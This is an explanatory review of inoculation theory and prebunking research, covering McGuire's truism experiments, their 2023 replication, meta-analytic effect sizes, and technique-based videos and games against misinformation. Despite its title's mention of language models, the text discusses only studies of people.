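# Inoculation and prebunking against manipulative persuasion, in people and in language models

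## What does it mean to inoculate someone against persuasion?

William McGuire, an American social psychologist, proposed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. It holds that people who have already met a weak version of an argument against a belief, together with its refutation, will give up less of the belief when they meet a strong version. McGuire took the name from medicine. A vaccine contains a virus too weak to cause disease but strong enough to trigger defences against a later infection, and he thought a weakened argument could protect a belief in the same way.

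Health researchers later used the method to protect teenagers' attitudes against peer pressure to smoke or drink. More recently, psychologists have applied it to misinformation, usually calling it "prebunking", and governments have run prebunking campaigns on social media.

### Origins

During the Second World War, the American army asked the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield to find a way to make soldiers resist the over-optimistic view that the war would soon end. As Vinson (1978) recounts in *Resistance to Persuasion*, a master's thesis on inoculation, they compared one-sided messages, which argued only that the war would last, with two-sided messages, which also discussed the opposing view. In 1953, Lumsdaine and Irving Janis extended the comparison to listeners who later encountered opposing propaganda, and concluded that two-sided messages left people better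 able to resist it.

The Korean War brought the subject to wider public attention. Twenty-one American prisoners of war and one British prisoner refused to go home when the fighting stopped in 1953, and moved to communist China instead. Press reports attributed this to sophisticated techniques of mental coercion, according to *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of the neuroscientist John Lilly and the brainwashing scare of those years. According to ProSocial World (2022), an American nonprofit, McGuire had such stories about American soldiers in mind and called the proposal "a vaccine for brainwash".

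### Selective exposure

In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire assumed that people protect their beliefs mostly by avoiding arguments against them, and seldom by building up reasons for them. This is the "selective exposure" postulate. Someone who never hears a belief challenged stays very confident of it but has no defense ready when they meet a strong counterargument. The beliefs people hold most confidently may therefore be the ones they are least able to defend. McGuire compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no resistance to the first infection.

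On this account, giving someone more reasons for a belief does little good. They already think the belief is safe, so the extra reasons seem obvious to them and they pay little attention.

In a companion paper, McGuire noted that Joseph Klapper had already called the postulate the most basic process established by mass media research in 1949. But Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, described the evidence for it as somewhat contradictory, and added that McGuire was not convinced that most attitudes are sheltered to any great extent.

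McGuire therefore tested the theory on what he called cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that people have never had to defend them. He found examples by surveying students and keeping the statements that most of them marked 15 on a 15-point scale of agreement. Nearly all were about health: people should brush their teeth after every meal, penicillin has been of great benefit to mankind, everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, and mental illness is not contagious. These are the beliefs most likely to have grown up in a germ-free environment. Foster was less sure, because a person may know that almost everybody holds a belief and still be able to think of a reasonable alternative, in which case the truism is not as defenceless as McGuire supposed.

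Vinson sums up McGuire's diagnosis as two obstacles to defending a truism. People who hold one are unmotivated to defend it because an attack seems impossible, and unpracticed because they have never faced an attack. An inoculation message has to address both obstacles.

### A message about medical check-ups

One of McGuire's truisms was "Everyone should see his doctor at least once a year". The message defending it had three paragraphs and was about 600 words long.

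McGuire began by agreeing with the reader that the belief was obviously true. He then warned that one occasionally hears misguided attacks on it, so it would be wise to know the fallacies in them. In the same paragraph, he presented the weakened attack by mentioning two objections without arguing for them. These were that yearly check-ups for everyone would swamp medical facilities and that they would interfere with medical specialisation. The second and third paragraphs refuted both objections in detail with what looked like factual information.

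A similar text on tooth brushing, in the appendix to Vinson's thesis, shows the tone. The objection is that brushing injures the gums and pushes them back. The reply is that eating damages the gums more than brushing does, and that it would be ridiculous to give up eating for that reason. The text adds that bleeding gums usually follow long neglect and come from too little brushing.

The strong attack came minutes to a week later, depending on the experiment, and also ran to about 600 words. McGuire began it by stating that, although the belief was common, modern research was beginning to show it was somewhat fallacious. He then developed the points about swamped facilities and specialisation at length, with supporting "facts" and no reply. Afterwards readers marked how far they still agreed with the truism. McGuire compared their answers with those of people who had read the attack without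 any defence, and in these founding experiments he found that the defences did protect the belief.

Some readers met a different attack, with two objections that their defence had never mentioned. The objections were that yearly check-ups would promote hypochondria and that people who developed symptoms would put off seeing a doctor until their next routine visit. Vinson points out that the medical analogy is awkward here, since nobody expects a vaccine against one strain of influenza to protect against another. McGuire still expected some protection. He thought that seeing a few objections refuted should make further objections on the same topic less impressive, and that readers who discovered their belief was open to attack should start looking for arguments to support it.

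Researchers call this kind of message, which states and refutes counterarguments, a *refutational defence*. McGuire compared it with a *supportive defence*, which gives only reasons in favour of the belief. The supportive message on check-ups had the same length and layout as the refutational one. In one version, the reasons were that doctors would catch illnesses early, when they are easier to cure, and that check-ups would reduce epidemics in the community. In Vinson's version of the analogy, a supportive defence is like a good diet, enough sleep and vitamins, which are good for general health but don't expose the body to the virus.

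The theory describes how to keep a belief in place, whether or not the belief is true. After the experiment, McGuire told the students that he had prepared both the defences and the attacks strictly as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence.

### Threat, forewarning and the right dose

An inoculation treatment has two components, one for each obstacle. Raising and refuting counterarguments gives people practice, and *threat* gives them motivation. *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion* (2016), a review of inoculation in health communication, defines threat as the recognition that one's existing position is vulnerable.

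Some researchers have used "threat" as a synonym for the warning at the start of an inoculation message, but Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, separates the two. A *forewarning* is a direct statement in the message that a persuasive or misleading message is coming. Compton's sample tells readers that their position is right, but that other people will try to change their minds with arguments strong enough to make them doubt it. Threat is an effect in the reader. A forewarning is a common way to produce it, but a counterargument can also do so by revealing that the other side has arguments. Compton therefore treats threat as necessary for inoculation and forewarning as optional. A forewarning alone, with no examples or refutations, is not inoculation in the full sense.

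Compton describes a threshold for threat. Readers need enough of it to start defending the belief, but any more seems to add little resistance. The older questionnaires measured threat as apprehension, something close to fear, while John Banas and Adam Richards argued in 2017 that the part that matters is the motivation to defend one's position.

The counterargument must be strong enough to provoke a defence but too weak to change the reader's mind. Most treatments weaken it by following it with a refutation, which also shows the reader how to answer an objection. This is one place where the comparison with vaccines is loose, because a healthy body makes antibodies automatically when it meets a virus, whereas a reader who meets a counterargument may not make the effort to answer it.

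### Reading, writing and playing

In a *passive* treatment, such as the check-up message, people read a refutation someone else has written. McGuire's students only had to underline the most important clause in each paragraph, which was meant both to hold their attention and to disguise the study's purpose. In an *active* treatment, people produce the refutation themselves. Vinson describes the early form as a sheet with a truism at the top, a one-sentence argument against it underneath, and a blank space for the student's reply.

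*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) notes that inoculation researchers no longer use these writing exercises. The active approach has come back as games, which *Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2026) classes as active inoculation.

### Prebunking and debunking

*Prebunking* inoculates people against misinformation before they encounter it, while *debunking* corrects it afterwards. *Pre Bunking and Debunking* (2025), a meta-analysis of both approaches, uses "misinformation" for all false information, whether or not it is meant to deceive, although the word can imply an honest mistake.

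McGuire made a similar distinction. Some of his readers received the defence only after the attack, which he called restoration rather than immunisation. Later researchers have also given inoculation messages to people who already hold the opposite view, which is called therapeutic inoculation. Compton observes that the parts of the message then swap roles, with the counterarguments reassuring these readers, who agree with them, and the refutations threatening them.

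Prebunking on a single topic closely follows the older method. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes a study on climate change in which researchers first warned participants that some political actors try to mislead people on the issue, then gave them facts and arguments against the misinformation they were about to see. This *issue-based* inoculation refutes particular claims on one topic, so it works only where the designers can guess what the attackers will say.

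Researchers later turned to *technique-based* inoculation, which teaches people to recognise a method of manipulation that recurs across topics. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) made a 19-second video about emotionally manipulative content and showed it to Instagram users in the United Kingdom. Such a video can prepare a viewer for a headline about vaccines or immigration without mentioning either subject. Some intermediate treatments keep to one topic, but their refutations explain the fallacy in the misleading argument rather than offering the contrary facts that McGuire would have used.

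The change of method also changes what counts as success. McGuire wanted a particular belief to survive an attack, and could measure that on a scale of agreement. A lesson about emotional manipulation instead aims to improve *discernment*, the ability to tell manipulative or false items from sound ones. Researchers have to test discernment with both kinds of item, because people with a *response bias*, a general tendency to call items false or manipulative whatever they are, will catch more of the manipulative ones without being any better at judging.

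### Sophistical arguments

Technique-based lessons suit errors that have a name and a recognisable pattern, because readers who know the pattern can look for it. One example is the appeal to nature, which treats something as good because it is natural. *5 logical fallacies*, a prebunking lesson in the newsletter Your Local Epidemiologist, describes such fallacies as statements that seem true but are often oversimplifications.

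A *sophistical argument*, one built to persuade but with a flaw that is hidden or hard to state, is harder to deal with. Vinson's appendix contains one, in a text attacking the habit of brushing after every meal. Well-off and college-educated people brush their teeth most, the argument goes, and they also have the most tooth decay; and in several societies decay became more common after people adopted the toothbrush. Even if these statistics are accurate, it does not follow that brushing harms the teeth, because the same groups may also eat more sugar, which could account for the decay. A reader who does not think of diet may be sure that something is wrong with the argument but be unable to say what. Inoculation in McGuire's sense depends on a refutation, so somebody has to find the flaw before anyone can write the message.

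### Effect sizes

Researchers often report how well a treatment worked as an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual scores. If inoculated readers average 11.5 on a 15-point scale after an attack, unprotected readers average 10, and the standard deviation is 3 points, *d* is 0.5.

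## Did the founding experiments work, and do they replicate?

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961, in *The Relative Efficacy of Various Types of Prior Belief-Defense in Producing Immunity Against Persuasion*. They gave students messages defending health truisms and, two days later, messages attacking them. Some truisms had a refutational defence before the attack, some a supportive defence, and some none. Each student was in several of these conditions, with a different truism in each. McGuire and Papageorgis also measured belief in truisms they had neither defended nor attacked.

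Vinson reports that belief in truisms the students had not seen attacked averaged 12.62 on the 15-point scale. An attack with no defence before it brought belief down to 6.64, slightly on the disbelieving side of the midpoint. Students who had a supportive defence before the attack ended at 7.39, which was not reliably better than having no defence, while those who had a refutational defence ended at about 10.3. The attack therefore lowered belief by about six points in undefended students and by a little over two in students with a refutational defence.

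Students who had only the supportive defence scored higher before the attack, averaging about 14.3 against 13.9 for those who had the refutational defence, but lower after it. The supportive defence made the belief look stronger but gave it almost no protection, which is called the "paper tiger" effect.

The experiment also compared reading with writing. Students who read a refutational defence ended at 11.5, or 11.1 if they also had to underline its main clauses. Students who had to write the refutation themselves ended at 9.2 with an outline and 9.5 without one. McGuire and Papageorgis had predicted that reading would do better, because people who have never defended a belief have little material to write with. Foster reports that the writing was indeed poor. About half the students without an outline produced at most one defensive argument, and those with an outline mostly reworded it.

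### Later experiments on truisms

McGuire ran several more experiments with the same design, and the size of the effect varied a good deal. In the experiment that used the messages about medical check-ups, participants did all the reading in one session. McGuire reports that the attack reduced belief from 12.44 to 9.94, while a refutational defence against the same objections held it at 12.16. In a 1964 experiment, the attack reduced belief by only about two points. The refutational defences again helped, but the attack did so little damage that the benefit was not statistically significant.

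Other researchers had more trouble replicating McGuire's results. In 1978 the communication researchers Albert Pryor and Thomas Steinfatt repeated his procedure with beliefs that students held at three strengths. For the most strongly held beliefs, every kind of defence gave complete protection, including the supportive kind that had failed in 1961. Pryor suspected that these beliefs were no longer truisms. Students had by then heard arguments on both sides, so they already had a reason to pay attention to a supportive message.

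Vinson tested the tooth-brushing belief in 1978 and found evidence for this suspicion. Students marked 15 on only 20 of 80 scales, whereas about 75 per cent of the students McGuire surveyed had marked 15 for the truisms.

Foster doubted that truisms were as defenceless as McGuire supposed, and ran a pilot study in which psychology students had five minutes to write arguments against a set of statements. At least three-quarters of the class strongly agreed with some of the statements, including McGuire's health truisms. The students wrote roughly as many arguments against the truisms as against the more disputed statements.

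### The registered replication

Fransen and colleagues carried out the first direct replication of the 1961 experiment in 2023. They could use some of the original wording because McGuire had deposited the messages with the American Documentation Institute. The study was a registered report, meaning the researchers committed to a design and analysis plan before collecting data.

Unlike the original, the replication ran online, left out the writing conditions, and gave each student the same kind of treatment on every topic. Students in the original had received a mixture of treatments, and one treatment could have affected how they responded to another.

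Fransen and colleagues had difficulty finding truisms. They wanted beliefs that averaged at least 13 on the 15-point scale, and tested candidates on 56 students. None of McGuire's truisms qualified, with averages ranging from 6.25 to 11.73. The researchers kept one anyway, on the great value of antibiotics, so that they could use McGuire's texts. Their second topic was a modern belief, that it is very important to invest in education.

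Students at three Dutch universities read essays of 700 to 800 words that either refuted objections to the two beliefs or only gave reasons to hold them. A third group read nothing. All three groups then rated their beliefs. Two to seven days later, they read an attack message of similar length on each topic and rated their beliefs again.

The analysis included 679 of the 1,331 students who started. The researchers removed 207 who had taken part more than once, 92 who did not finish the first session or left no email address, and 165 who did not return in time. They also removed 188 who had rated one or both beliefs below 10, and so did not hold them firmly enough for the test.

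The last exclusion used ratings that students gave after the treatment, so it would also have removed anyone whose belief the inoculation essay itself had pushed below 10. The final group sizes do not suggest that this happened often, since there were 233 students in the inoculation group, 234 in the supportive group and 212 in the untreated group.

The table gives the results on the 15-point scale. The first three columns average the two topics.

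| Treatment | Belief before attack | Belief after attack | Fall | Fall, antibiotics | Fall, education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 | 1.40 | 3.04 |
| Supportive defence | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 | 2.22 | 2.59 |
| Inoculation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.74 |

Inoculated students lost 0.82 points less than untreated students and 1.00 point less than students who had read a supportive defence. Both differences were statistically significant (*d* of roughly 0.4 and 0.5). The 1961 article reported too little to calculate exact effect sizes, but Fransen and colleagues' conservative estimates convert to about 0.9 against no treatment and 0.7 against a supportive defence. The advantage over a supportive defence is therefore compatible with the original estimate, but the advantage over no treatment was about half as large as in 1961.

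The result was less consistent when the researchers analysed each topic separately. On education, inoculation beat both the supportive defence and no treatment. On antibiotics, it beat the supportive defence, but the difference of 0.34 points from no treatment could easily have been chance. Fransen and colleagues suggest that McGuire's antibiotics texts, by then more than 60 years old, may have lost their credibility.

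Some of the difference between topics comes from the students' starting beliefs. Untreated students began with a belief in education of 13.87, while those who had just read the inoculation essay began at 13.26, so the essay's objections may have lowered their belief before the attack. After the attack, inoculated students were 0.7 points above untreated ones on education and 0.5 points above them on antibiotics. Measured by final belief, the two topics look much more alike, and the benefit on education is only about half as large as when it is measured by how far each group's belief fell.

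The supportive defence did as badly as McGuire would have expected. Students who read it had the highest average belief before the attack, but afterwards their average was almost the same as that of students who had read nothing.

### The pooled evidence

The largest summary of this research, John Banas and Stephen Rains's *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010), predates the replication, which Rains co-wrote. Across 41 comparisons with 10,660 people, inoculation protected attitudes better than no treatment (*d* = 0.43). Across 19 comparisons, it protected them better than supportive messages did (*d* = 0.22). If individual scores on a 15-point scale have a standard deviation of 3 points, these effects amount to about 1.3 and 0.7 points.

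These averages include none of McGuire's own studies, because McGuire had not reported enough statistics. The meta-analysis is therefore a useful check on the founding experiments, and it reaches the same general conclusion. The replication also found almost exactly the same effect as the meta-analysis when comparing inoculation with no treatment.

Inoculation's advantage over supportive messages is smaller in the meta-analysis than in the replication. One likely reason is that many later studies used disputed issues, on which people have a reason to read supporting arguments carefully. Pryor explained the 1978 results the same way.

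Fransen and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the studies behind these averages. Only about half included a supportive message, although the theory's central claim is that inoculation works better than such a message. Many also measured attitudes only once, after the attack, so a higher score could mean either that the treatment made people resistant or that it raised their support for the position before the attack.

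Banas and Rains also tested four factors that might make inoculation work better or worse. They found no significant increase in resistance when people reported more threat or when the issue mattered more to them personally. McGuire had expected protection to grow for a while after the treatment, as people collected arguments of their own, and then to fade, but the pooled data did not show this pattern. Resistance also did not differ significantly between attacks that used the objections the message had refuted and attacks that used different ones.

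Comparisons of this kind are fairly weak evidence, because the experiments also differed in topic, audience and wording, which could hide a real effect. Still, the predictions about threat and delay come directly from McGuire's account of why inoculation works, and a large body of experiments gave them no clear support.

### Does threat explain the protection?

McGuire's explanation for inoculation is that the message makes readers feel that their belief is vulnerable, which motivates them to prepare arguments for it. The replication reports no measure of either step, so it supports the claim that inoculation protects beliefs but doesn't test this explanation.

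The early evidence for the role of threat came from experiments that tried to raise or lower it. As Vinson recounts, McGuire and Papageorgis found in 1962 that forewarned students ended with an average belief of 11.67, against 10.93 for those who were not forewarned. The whole gain came from students with supportive defences, which fits the theory well because those defences carry no threat of their own. In 1965, Anderson and McGuire found that reassuring students about a belief beforehand made a supportive defence less effective but did not weaken refutational defences.

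Other results fitted less well. McGuire predicted that supportive arguments would do more good after a refutational defence than before it, because by then the reader would be worried enough to use them. For the same reason, defences of any kind should have worked better after the attack than before it. Neither difference was appreciable. In 1964 McGuire found that students resisted better when the treatment was more threatening, as expected, but also when it was more reassuring. McGuire proposed that reassurance helps when it follows a threat. That relies on the kind of order effect that had not appeared in the earlier experiment, although Vinson suggests that the messages in that experiment may have come too close together for their order to matter.

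In these experiments, McGuire inferred threat from the design. According to Compton, researchers did not consistently measure how threatened people felt until the late 1980s. Once they did, they found that inoculation messages raise threat, but that people who report more threat are not more resistant.

Compton answers that threat works as a threshold, which could be right. Inoculation messages have never produced more than moderate threat, and when Michael Pfau and colleagues wrote a stronger forewarning in 2010, it produced no more threat than the usual kind. If nearly everyone who reads an inoculation message passes the threshold, differences above it would not predict anything. But the results would look the same if threat played no part. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need a treatment that refutes counterarguments without making anyone feel threatened, but according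 to McGuire's theory, merely mentioning a counterargument is threatening.

The older questionnaires emphasized fear, which may also have been the wrong thing to measure. Compton reports that Banas and Richards's newer motivation scale is more closely related to resistance.

Another difficulty is the source of the threat. Compton and Ivanov found that the forewarning and the refuted counterarguments both produce threat, but that the forewarning may produce most of it. Yet a forewarning is optional in an inoculation message, and McGuire's check-up message contained only a mild one.

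Inoculation also seems to work on people who don't already hold the belief it is meant to protect. In *The Role of Threat and Counterarguing in Therapeutic Inoculation*, Ivanov, Rains and colleagues build on their earlier finding that inoculation messages changed the attitudes of people who had been neutral or opposed, and then protected the new attitudes. McGuire's kind of threat cannot easily explain this, because a person who disagrees with a position has no reason to worry that others will attack it. Liu, King and Niederdeppe (2022), in *Testing Mechanisms and Effects of Opposition-Targeted Inoculation and Visual Strategies*, propose that such readers may instead feel a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. This explanation would cover more cases, but it is a different theory from McGuire's.

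### Do inoculated people argue back?

The second step of the explanation is counterarguing, in which readers think of replies to the attack. In an early experiment with a week between defence and attack, McGuire tested this by asking students to write arguments against the attack message. Vinson reports that students with a refutational defence wrote somewhat more arguments, but the difference was well short of statistical significance. Judges rated the quality of defended students' arguments 3.19 on a five-point scale, against 3.01 for the others. Vinson had little confidence in these ratings because the judges were high-school teachers with no training in assessing arguments.

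Later evidence is somewhat better. Compton cites a 2006 study by Pfau and colleagues in which inoculation messages led people to have more thoughts about the issue. Inoculated people also talk about it more. In a 2015 study by Ivanov and colleagues, threat seemed to increase the number of conversations people had and the number of people they spoke to. The researchers had expected people to be seeking reassurance, but found no evidence of this.

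For the theory to be right, inoculation must prompt extra thoughts and conversations, and these must be why people resist the attack. Liu and colleagues tested that link in a randomised experiment on a proposal to restrict the marketing of sugary drinks to young people. Their inoculation message warned readers about the drinks industry's coming arguments and criticised its motives. Immediately afterwards, the industry's message reduced support for the policy less among these readers, and both counterarguing and anger mediated the difference. After a week, the researchers no longer found this effect.

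This is some of the more direct support for counterarguing. However, Liu and colleagues could randomly assign only the messages, not whether readers became angry or argued back. Readers who already distrusted the industry might have done both and also been harder to persuade. McGuire's original account also doesn't include anger, and a message that attacks an opponent's motives may work differently from one that only answers arguments.

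The early results may also have a simpler explanation. Perhaps readers remembered that somebody had already answered the attack's arguments and took them less seriously. This would require no alarm and no practice in arguing, and it would fit the finding that students did better when they read a finished refutation than when they had to write one. In the experiment with the one-week gap, students who had read a refutation of the same arguments rated the attack's credibility at 45.20 on a scale that went up to 70, compared with 53.69 among those who had seen no defence, a statistically significant difference. These ratings are consistent with the simpler explanation but don't establish it, because a reader who silently argued against the attack would also have found it less credible.

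## Can people be taught to recognise manipulation techniques in general?

McGuire wrote both the defences and the attacks in his experiments, so he knew which objections his readers would meet. People who design campaigns against misinformation seldom know this. They can sometimes guess, because old stories come back. *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rumour from the 1800s that the smallpox vaccine turned people into human-cow hybrids. The recent claim that COVID-19 vaccines alter a person's DNA is similar enough that campaigners could have prepared for it. But most false claims are harder to foresee, and *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* calls inoculation against specific arguments unfeasible given how fast people now produce misinformation.

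Some misleading messages contain no false claim to refute. *Tune in to the prebunking network!* (Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline reporting that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline implied that the vaccine had caused the death, but reported only that the death came after the vaccination. The paper cites an estimate that misleading headlines of this sort reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as falsehoods flagged by fact-checkers. The estimate takes into account how many people saw each kind of item.

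Technique-based inoculation is meant to deal with both problems, because a lesson about a recurring fallacy or emotional appeal could help with claims nobody has made yet. This approach also lets designers stay out of political arguments. Roozenbeek, Lewandowsky and van der Linden explain in *Prebunking: how to build resilience against online misinformation* that their videos avoid saying what is true or false because doing so often provokes strong disagreement.

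Harjani and colleagues expect issue-based messages to give deeper protection on their own topic than general training in manipulation techniques does. The general approach also assumes that these techniques account for much of a message's persuasive effect. According to *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, researchers have paid comparatively little attention to whether this is true.

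### Fake experts and false balance

In an early test, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*) used an example from the tobacco industry to teach Americans about a manipulation technique, then showed them the same technique in a message about climate change.

Their first experiment, with 714 people, dealt with *false balance*, or giving a fringe view the same weight as a well-supported one. The inoculation text explained how tobacco companies had staged a debate to make scientists look divided. Participants then read a mock news article that presented climate scientists and contrarians as two equal sides. Afterwards they estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming (the true figure is about 97 per cent).

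People who read nothing estimated the level of agreement at 68.9 per cent on average, compared with 63.5 per cent for those who read only the article and 70.0 per cent for those who read the inoculation text first. The inoculation therefore offset the article's effect. Another group, who read before the article that studies had found 97 per cent agreement, gave a much higher average estimate of 86.1 per cent, and adding the inoculation text did not raise it further.

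The supportive message had given readers the same number that the researchers then asked about, so this result is only weak evidence for a supportive defence, which McGuire would not have expected to do better. Neither message had a statistically significant effect on how far people accepted human-caused warming, and the differences were small.

The second experiment, with 392 people, dealt with *fake experts*, spokespeople who seem to have relevant expertise but don't. The attack message came from the website of the Oregon Petition, which denies that greenhouse gases are disrupting the climate and was signed by more than 31,000 people with science degrees. Signing required only a bachelor's degree in science, and over 99 per cent of the signatories had no expertise in climate science. The inoculation text used an old cigarette advertisement in which 20,679 physicians vouched for Lucky Strikes.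 It said that similar tactics appear in the climate debate, but did not mention the petition. Readers therefore had to recognise the trick in a new example, though they knew to expect it in the climate debate.

The petition lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 54.5 to 44.5 per cent among people who were not inoculated. Inoculated people estimated 51.6 per cent if they read the petition and 50.4 per cent if they did not. Cook and colleagues report that these average effects were not statistically significant. The result was clearer among people who strongly support unregulated markets. The petition affected them most, and the inoculation removed this effect.

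Schmid-Petri and Bürger (2021), in *The effect of misinformation and inoculation*, repeated the second experiment with 629 people in Germany but did not find the same result. Their participants began with an estimate of 77.5 per cent, and the petition lowered it by only 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant, so the inoculation had little effect to prevent. The German participants were unusually well educated and few strongly supported unregulated markets, so the people who had benefited most in the American experiment were largely missing. The replication leaves the original finding without independent support, but it doesn't show that the lesson fails when an attack does persuade people.

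### Learning by making misinformation

Cook's participants read an explanation. In 2019, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists at Cambridge, published a test of a free browser game called *Bad News*. In the game, which takes about 15 minutes, the player produces fake news on a simulated social network. Over six levels, players earn badges for impersonating other accounts, stirring up emotion, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting critics and trolling.

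The game is based on the idea that people who have used a trick themselves will recognise it when someone uses it on them. Players rated the reliability of a few social media posts before and after the game, and they rated the misleading ones lower afterwards. But the study had no control group, so players might have given lower ratings the second time because they were seeing the posts again or had worked out what the researchers wanted.

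Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020), in *Good News about Bad News*, addressed this by randomly assigning 196 people to play either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. They also used more test items (18 fake headlines). The *Bad News* players improved more at spotting the techniques than the other group, and became more confident in their judgements.

This makes it much more likely that the game itself caused the change, but it doesn't rule out response bias. Researchers still disagree about whether response bias explains the change. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications in which belief in true posts fell about as much as belief in false ones.

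Another concern was that researchers had written the test items to display the techniques. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) therefore used misinformation that had gone viral on social media. In two experiments with 2,188 people, the game also increased resistance to real examples that used the techniques it teaches. The participants came through the game's own website, so they had already chosen to play a game about fake news and may have been unusually willing to learn from it.

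### A lesson on false dichotomies

Games reach only people who decide to play them. Roozenbeek and van der Linden then worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, on short videos that could run as advertisements. One video teaches viewers to recognise the *false dichotomy*, which presents two options as the only ones when there are others.

Van der Linden describes the video in a book excerpt published by CREST, a British centre for security research. The video first warns viewers that someone may try to manipulate their opinion. It then uses a scene from *Star Wars* in which Anakin Skywalker tells his mentor Obi-Wan Kenobi, "If you're not with me, then you're my enemy." The video explains that this is a false dichotomy because disagreeing with someone does not make you their enemy, and Obi-Wan is trying to stop Anakin from joining the dark side.

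The example is deliberately harmless. Few viewers have a political stake in Anakin's quarrel, so they can examine the structure of the argument without feeling that anyone is attacking their side. The same structure appears in more serious material. Van der Linden mentions an Islamic State recruitment video aimed at Western Muslims, "There is no life without Jihad", which offers viewers a choice between joining and having a meaningless life.

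A false dichotomy wrongly assumes that there are only two options. The reasoning that follows is often valid, because if one of two options must be right and the first is wrong, then the second is right. To check a new case, a reader can identify the two options and ask whether it is possible to accept both, reject both or choose something else.

In one test post, the writer asks why America should help illegal immigrants when it should be helping homeless Americans. A viewer who has learned the lesson should notice that a government could help both groups, or neither.

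A lesson on false dichotomies teaches people to ask whether there are only two options, but answering that question can take knowledge of the subject. Some choices do have only two options, and a government with a fixed budget may have to cut one programme to pay for another. Someone who calls every "either/or" statement a false dichotomy has learned to spot only the wording, and will sometimes reject a fair description of a trade-off.

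### The experiments on five videos

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested this video and four others in six randomised experiments with 6,464 Americans. The other four covered emotionally manipulative language, incoherence (arguments that contradict each other), scapegoating, and *ad hominem* attacks, which target a person instead of their argument. In each experiment, just over 1,000 participants watched either one of the 90-second videos or a video of similar length about freezer burn.

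All participants then rated ten invented social media posts. For each post, they saw at random either a version that used the technique or a neutral version of similar content and length. None of the posts covered the same topics as the videos. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the post used the technique, that they were confident in this judgement, that the post was trustworthy and that they would share it.

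For every outcome except confidence, the researchers measured discernment, the gap between a person's ratings of the manipulative and the neutral posts. The table gives the difference between the video and control groups as *d*. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Video | Recognising the technique | Confidence (manipulative posts) | Judging trustworthiness | Choosing what to share |
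|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | not measured | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.04* | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

All five videos helped people recognise the technique. The false dichotomy video had a *d* of 0.68, which means its average viewer did better than about three-quarters of the control group. The effects on trust and sharing were smaller. The same video had a *d* of 0.22 for sharing, which puts its average viewer ahead of about 59 per cent of the control group.

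Some of the gain in recognition may have come from learning a term. When asked whether a post contained a false dichotomy, people who had just heard the term explained had an obvious advantage over people who had watched a film about freezer burn. But this can't explain the whole gain, because participants in the experiments on emotional language were asked only whether a post was manipulative, a familiar word, and the effects were still 0.49 and 0.67.

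Rating a post's manipulativeness first might make people more careful about saying they would share it. Roozenbeek and colleagues therefore varied the order of the questions when they repeated the emotional language experiment, and found that the video's effect did not depend on it. They also found no consistent sign that the videos worked better for people with particular political views, levels of education or styles of thinking.

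A list of written tips on spotting false news improved people's ability to detect false headlines by a *d* of 0.20. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the effects of their videos as generally larger, which is true for recognising techniques. But the video experiments' closest measure to detecting false headlines is judging trustworthiness, where the effects ranged from 0.10 to 0.44, so the advantage over the tips is much less clear.

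### The YouTube test

Participants in these experiments had agreed to watch a video and knew they would answer questions about posts. Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as advertisements on YouTube, to see what happens when people come across them by accident. The campaign reached about 5.4 million American adults who had recently watched political or news videos, and about 967,000 of them watched for at least 30 seconds.

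Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30 per cent of these viewers one headline and asked which technique, if any, it contained, with four possible answers. One headline read, "People are either part of the solution or they are part of the problem." The researchers collected 11,432 answers from viewers and 11,200 from a control group of similar users who had not seen the advertisement. Half of the viewers who answered did so more than 18 hours after watching.

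Viewers gave the right answer about 5 per cent more often than the control group. The overall effect size was 0.09 on Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions. When about half the answers are right, that is a difference of four or five percentage points. Before the study, the researchers had set 0.10 as the smallest effect they would consider meaningful, so the overall result fell just short. The false dichotomy video exceeded that threshold at 0.13, while the emotional language video reached only 0.05.

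Roozenbeek and colleagues reply that a small effect can be worthwhile when each view costs about five cents. That may be right, but the test has two weaknesses that the laboratory experiments did not have. All six headlines contained a technique, so the results can't show whether viewers also became more likely to see manipulation where there was none. People could also skip the advertisement, and the study included only viewers who had let it run for at least 30 seconds. The control group was not selected for patience or interest in this way. If patient people are better at such questions, the video did not cause all of the 5 per cent difference.

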